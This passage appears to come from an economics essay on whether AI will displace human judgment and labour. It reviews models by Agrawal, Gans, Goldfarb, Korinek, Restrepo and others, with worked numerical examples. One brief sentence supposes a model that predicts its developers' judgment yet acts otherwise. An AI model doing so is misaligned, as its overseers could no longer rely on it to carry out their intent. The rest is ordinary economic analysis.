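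Prat also points out that people react to the algorithms that assess them. Consultants already advise applicants on how to get in, and if the university changes its criteria, applicants will change what they submit. The old data will then no longer describe the people who apply, and there is no data on how people behave under a rule that nobody has tried. This is a serious problem for a machine that learns only from the university's records, but less so for one that can forecast the effects of untried policies, as Vivalt's evidence suggests AI can to some extent. Human admissions officers have no data on untried rules either.

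### Taking over without judging well

A machine can take over a decision even when a person would make it better. Agrawal and colleagues showed this in the 2016 draft by assuming that people who monitor more kinds of decision become worse at spotting hidden costs in each. Suppose a manager is responsible for three kinds, each with one hidden cost, and catching these costs would save 10, 4 and 1. She catches 50% of hidden costs if she monitors all three kinds, 60% with two and 70% with one. She does best by monitoring the first two, which saves 8.4 on average, compared with 7.5 for all three and 7 for the first alone. She therefore leaves the third kind to the machine, although she would have improved on its decisions.

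The manager still has formal authority over the third kind of decision, but the machine has what Agrawal and colleagues call real authority. They also find that when high-stakes decisions become more common, people concentrate on fewer kinds of decision and leave more to machines. Human judgment can therefore play a smaller role because people are busy, even if no machine learns to judge.

Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that judgment is no longer scarce. Lovén says an AI model produces "competent-looking judgment" at almost no extra cost when it ranks job applications, writes a peer review or certifies a compliance report. Four other things become scarce instead: evidence that someone has checked the result, the social authority to make it count, a record of where it came from, and the public's tolerance for delegated thinking.

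Some of the disagreement is about what counts as judgment. Lovén includes drafting a list of possible diagnoses, which Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb would call prediction. Ranking job applications is a better example for the objection. If an employer asks for a ranking without saying how much experience matters compared with qualifications, the system still produces one, so it has supplied the weights itself. That is judgment in the narrow sense, though possibly bad judgment, and the employer may never notice it was made. Lovén's article is an opinion piece with no data, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But it suggests a different future for human work, in which people are valuable for checking and authorising judgments they no longer make.

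### Whose judgment a machine applies

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb reply that machines don't really decide. According to *Power and Prediction Book Summary*, their 2022 book argues that when a machine appears to decide, it is combining a prediction with judgment that people have already codified. Someone may have supplied that judgment years earlier and far away, but it is still human. The question then becomes whose judgment it is. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022) predict in their article *From prediction to transformation* that when predictions are extremely accurate, the right to decide will move to wherever judgment is still needed.

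In an interview on the Justified Posteriors podcast, Goldfarb said that a company choosing an AI vendor is delegating its sense of what matters, so it should work out what it wants before the vendor persuades it to want something else. He described the head of AI at a large healthcare organisation, who used to build tools and now hears from 20 or more vendors a week and picks one or two. He has to know which decisions his colleagues insist on controlling and who would resist a change. Seth Benzell, one of the hosts, said that this sounded like a good job for an AI. Goldfarb conceded that an AI could do it in principle, but thought that was a long way off.

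The reply is persuasive as an account of responsibility. If a bank's software refuses honest customers, the people who set its payoffs shouldn't be able to blame the software. But it is a weaker defence of human work, because codified judgment can run in a million places at once, so demand for judgment could be enormous even if very few people were needed to supply it. The 2022 book's own example is credit card networks, where a few companies now hold power that might have been spread across many merchants. Goldfarb accepts that at the limit "a small number of players have extraordinary power", because AI scales the judgment of whoever builds it.

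A machine also may not apply its builder's judgment. A model could predict its developers' judgment perfectly and still do something else, and then it would be misleading to say that the decision was theirs.

### Human wants as the final standard

Goldfarb's most basic reply is that machines will always need people to tell them what is worth having. He assumes that the machines' goal is to help humans, or at least some humans. Even under full automation, he said on the Justified Posteriors podcast, the machines "need us, our judgment to know what our wants and needs are". This is a version of the book's claim that only humans can express the relative rewards of different actions. Goldfarb thinks full automation is far off, because people still have to tell their AI agents what they want and check on them occasionally. He doesn't know whether machines will learn to infer the unstated parts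 of a goal.

The reply may well be right about whose wants count, but it substitutes wants for the process of discovering them. In the 2019 model, judgment is the time and effort of working out a payoff, and only that effort could earn anyone a wage. A patient deciding about an operation is the final authority on how much she dreads the recovery. Nobody pays her for that, though she may well pay a doctor to help her think it through. If a machine asked better questions than the doctor, or predicted the patient's conclusion from her earlier choices, the doctor would lose that work even though the patient's wants would still decide the matter.

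Some people earn money by saying what they want, such as paid members of consumer panels. But a company needs very little of its customers' time to learn their preferences. To find out what ten million customers like, it can ask a few thousand of them or watch what they all buy.

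## What human work is worth if machines also judge

How much people can earn by judging depends on what else could do the judging, and at what price. The main economic point of the full-automation objection is that prediction and judgment can remain complements while the gain from better prediction goes to whoever supplies judgment most cheaply.

Suppose the patient choosing between a drug and an operation has a perfect diagnosis, with the same invented payoffs as before. A human adviser with a judgment efficiency of 0.95 raises her payoff from the drug's 0.7 to 0.8075, so she would pay the adviser up to 0.1075. Then a machine with a judgment efficiency of 0.90 becomes available at 0.01 per decision. She would get 0.755 after paying for the machine, so the adviser is now worth only 0.0525 to her. If the machine's efficiency improves to 0.95, the adviser is worth 0.01, the price of the machine.

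| The patient's alternative to the adviser | Adviser's value with a diagnosis | Adviser's value without one |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody judges | 0.1075 | 0.0161 |
| Machine with efficiency 0.90 | 0.0525 | 0.0161 |
| Machine with efficiency 0.95 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

Beside the slower machine, the diagnosis still makes the adviser more valuable, as the economists' argument predicts. Beside the equally good machine it makes no difference to the adviser at all. Judgment itself is still worth far more with a diagnosis than without one, but the patient keeps the gain, or the machine's owner does if no competitor holds the price down. (Oddly, the adviser should hope that a monopolist sells the machine, because a higher price for the machine lets the adviser charge more too.)

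### Wages when machines can do every task

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how this kind of competition would affect wages across an economy. It divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. At any time, machines can do every task below some threshold and only people can do the rest, but the threshold keeps rising. The tasks are complements, and judgment is one more set of tasks in the ranking.

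Automation at first raises wages, because making the automated tasks plentiful makes the remaining human ones more valuable. But displaced workers crowd into those remaining tasks. Labour stops being scarce once the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K and L are the amounts of capital and labour in comparable units. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this happens when machines can do about 91% of tasks. From then on, a worker earns no more than a unit of capital does, even though some tasks still require people. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, total wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks and soon afterwards fall by about 85%, so rising pay is weak evidence that pay will keep rising.

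In the long run, a great deal depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there is, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save. If there is no limit, wages depend on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages keep pace with output as long as machines take over no more than 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but more slowly than output. Above 18%, they end up stagnant. Labour's share of income settles at a positive level in the slow case and goes to zero in the other two. (The published proposition has the share going to one in the middle case, but that conflicts with the growth rates given beside it.)

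Human work could also stay scarce because society chooses to keep it so. Korinek and Suh point out that a society might reserve some jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges, and that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. A courtroom judge would then have the job because the law required a human, even if a machine judged better.

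In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can do all valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and supplementary if it can. He suggests that bottlenecks include energy, science and decision making, and that supplementary work might include judicial work and hospitality. He proves that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, because leaving any kind to a fixed number of people would hold back the rest of the economy. People may keep some of the supplementary work, and they may also work alongside machines on the bottlenecks.

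In either case, workers can earn no more than the cost of the compute that could replace them. If reproducing an adviser's work for a year took 1,000 units of compute at $20 each, the adviser could earn at most $20,000 a year, however valuable the advice was. Supplementary work pays less than this limit, since otherwise employers would automate it. Because compute keeps growing while the number of people doesn't, labour's share of income approaches zero.

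This doesn't mean wages go to zero. Restrepo shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as in an economy with no AI, because some of them could otherwise withdraw and produce things the old way. The argument fails if production also needs something else that is scarce, such as land, because the people who withdrew would have to outbid the AI economy for it. It also concerns total wages, so some workers could still lose. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the "collapse" in wages returns them to what people would earn with no automation at all. In both papers, workers can lose a great deal compared with their best years and still be no poorer than they would have been without machines.

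In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) similarly find explosive growth and stagnant long-run wages when automation depends on accumulated data.

### When people still have some tasks

Gans and Goldfarb's answer concerns the stage before machines can do everything. *O-Ring Automation* (2026) studies jobs in which a worker does several tasks whose qualities multiply, so one bad task spoils the whole output. The name comes from the faulty seal that caused the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. When a machine takes over a task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better.

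Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a job has four tasks and the worker has one unit of time. The quality of each task is twice the time spent on it, up to a maximum of 1, and output is the product of the four qualities. If the worker spends a quarter of the time on each task, each has a quality of 0.5 and output is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625. Now machines take over two of the tasks and do them at quality 0.5, no better than the worker did. The worker can now spend half the time on each of the other two, which raises their quality to 1 and output to 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.25.

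Next, the employer considers a machine of quality 0.9 for a third task. It is much better than the first two machines, and much better than the worker was at the start, but it would lower output to 0.225. The worker already does that task perfectly and can't use the extra time to improve the last one. As Goldfarb put it to Justified Posteriors, a machine has to be better than a person who spends all their time on the few remaining tasks. In this example, a machine needs a quality of only about 0.21 to be worth using for the first task and 0.30 for the second, but it needs a quality of 1 for the third. (The maximum matters. If quality could keep rising with time, a machine of quality 0.5 would be good enough for the third task, though the last would need a quality of 2.)

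Better machines can also make the worker more valuable. If the two machines each improved from 0.5 to 1, output would rise from 0.25 to 1 without any change in what the worker does. The claim about judgment is one case of this, with judgment among the tasks that machines can't yet do well. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation, and that standard measures of a job's exposure to AI overstate job losses when tasks are complements.

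Higher output per worker doesn't guarantee more work, though. Imas gives the example, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten and customers still want only ten in total, nine workers lose their jobs. Wages also depend on which tasks the machine takes. Goldfarb cites work by David Autor and Neil Thompson suggesting that when a machine takes over the part of a job that needed rare skills, more people can do the rest, and wages are likely to fall. Judgment might be the rare skill in only some jobs.

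The protection ends once machines match the focused worker on every task. With three perfect machines and one perfect worker, output is 1 and would fall to zero if the worker left. Once a fourth perfect machine can do the worker's task, the worker is worth only what that machine costs, like the patient's adviser. A reader commenting on Imas's article applied this to office workers: "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". Employers also have more reason to automate the last task than any earlier one. Imas imagines spending $10 million to automate one task, which saves a whole salary if that task is the only one left but not if 19 others remain. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose job is mostly one task, than about management consultants.

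The Marginal Revolution blog post *O-Ring Automation* (2026) took the paper as a sign that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse. But the result about labour income covers only partial automation, so it can't be used to predict how long partial automation will last.

Workers can lose from being replaceable even if they keep their jobs. Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, models people who value knowing that the output depends on them. They lose some of that value when a convincing demonstration shows that a machine could do the job, even if the employer never buys the machine. If wages adjust fully, the employer has to pay more to offset the loss, which makes automation more attractive. If wages adjust only partly, the worker bears some of the loss. Restrepo's title makes a related point about whole economies. If half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse,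 but with general AI nobody would miss us.

### Evidence from programming

Programming is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI already does so much of the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

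We would expect both findings if the remaining human tasks limit output, but neither shows that judgment is the limit. Releases could lag behind coding because testing is slow, because managers haven't reorganised the work, or because customers don't want more software (downloads did not rise to match the extra coding). Likewise, a person who steers a code change may be deciding what the software is for, or may just be catching a mistake, which is closer to prediction.

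Neither finding shows that the bottleneck will last. Both describe the tools and working habits of one period, and companies have the most reason to automate whichever task holds up the rest. DeepMind's figure also measures how many changes involve a person, not how much the person adds, so it could stay high while the human contribution shrank. A more informative study would follow the same kind of project through several generations of AI and measure how much worse the results are without human help.

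### Where people would go if AI were a genius

*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models much more capable AI, taking up the idea of "a country of geniuses in a data center" from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In the model, questions are points on a line, and everyone knows the answer to one question in the middle. Routine workers answer other questions by extrapolating from the known one. Their answers are worth 1 − d/q at distance d from it, and nothing beyond distance q. Geniuses can work out the exact answer to any question, but the effort grows with distance, so their answers are worth 1 − ηd². AI geniuses work in the same way, except that their effort grows faster, at a higher rate η_AI, and a manager can use any number of them.

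The human genius's advantage over the AI is (η_AI − η)d², so it grows with d, a question's distance from existing knowledge. Suppose q is 0.4, η is 1 and η_AI is 3. For a question at distance 0.1, the routine worker's answer is worth 0.75, the AI's 0.97 and the human genius's 0.99. At distance 0.5, the maximum in the model, the routine worker is no help, the AI's answer is worth 0.25 and the human genius's 0.75. A manager with few human geniuses should therefore send them to the most distant questions and let AI handle the nearer ones.

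Routine workers keep their usual questions in the short run, because organisations are slow to change. In the long run, AI may displace them completely. Agrawal and colleagues say this happens if AI comes close enough to human geniuses in efficiency, but in their model it doesn't have to come very close. AI replaces every routine worker if η_AI is at most 1/q², which is 6.25 in the example and always more than 4, because they assume that q is less than a half. An AI with η_AI below 4 gives useful answers across the whole line, so it would displace all the routine workers even if it were several times less efficient than a human genius.

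Human geniuses keep their role only because Agrawal and colleagues assume that AI is never more efficient than a genius. If the two were equally efficient, the human advantage would be zero at every distance. If AI were more efficient, a manager with unlimited AI would never find a person the best choice to answer any question. The model also assumes that payoffs are known from the start, so nobody in it exercises judgment in the sense of the 2019 chapter, and it doesn't include wages. The model is hard to read as a reply to the full-automation objection, and it reaches much the same conclusion for most knowledge workers. However, Agrawal and colleagues add that AI may turn out to be more valuable as a tool for people than as an independent worker.

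### What would still be scarce

In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a comment on that paper, Garicano (2025) asks what would be scarce once AI was plentiful. If there are more problems worth solving than computers can handle, people are valuable because they save computing time. If computing is plentiful but every job still requires a human for judgment, accountability or some physical act, all the income goes to labour, and the gaps between workers' wages narrow. People are in serious trouble only if computing is plentiful and AI can finish jobs alone. Then everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, and the income goes to whoever owns the problems. Garicano puts today's radiology in the second scenario, because legal liability and the variation between real cases keep a person in each job.

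Autonomous AI might not stay plentiful relative to the work available. Entrepreneurs can turn vague needs into well-defined problems at a cost C, which covers specifying the job, finding the data and checking the result. If AI can solve such a problem with probability z, and a solution is worth 1, creating more problems is profitable as long as C is less than z. Entrepreneurs will do so until computing is scarce again and its price reaches z − C. With z = 0.8 and C = 0.3, that price would be 0.5, and people could again earn something by saving computing time. Garicano concludes that human workers would be displaced as horses were only if AI is autonomous, there is more computing than the available problems can use, and defining new problems is too expensive.

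This usefully corrects the idea that capable AI must make human work worthless, but it assumes that entrepreneurs can keep creating equally valuable problems at the same cost. If they create the best ones first, they might stop early. As in Restrepo's model, a wage that depends on saving computing time is positive but not necessarily high.

Checking the result may be the hardest part of Garicano's cost to reduce. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, so verification, not intelligence, limits growth. Unless the capacity to verify grows, they expect the economy to produce things that only look useful. Their argument gives a more formal basis to Lovén's suggestion that people will be valuable for checking judgments they no longer make. But much of verification is itself prediction,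 since it means finding out whether an answer is right, and machines may become cheaper at that too. People would keep the work longer where only a human signature counts, or where nobody trusts one machine to check another.

Goldfarb also expects bottlenecks to hold the economy back. Asked on Justified Posteriors about annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) by 2050, he forecast 2 to 3%, and he barely changed his answer when asked to suppose that AI would outperform top humans by 2030. "I just think there's a lot of bottlenecks in the economy," he said. When pressed for the biggest one, he replied that we would find out. He added that if robots made medicine very cheap it would become a smaller part of GDP, much as farming has, so people could become far better off without the growth figures showing it. (In the mildest of the scenarios for 2030 in Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026),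 *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.)

Slow growth would help workers only if the bottleneck were something people do. It might instead be land, energy or minerals, whose owners would then collect the gains. Korinek and Suh add such a fixed resource to their model and give it a 10% share of income, while assuming that some tasks will always need humans. In their simulation, wages peak after about ten years, and labour is no longer scarce after 25 years.
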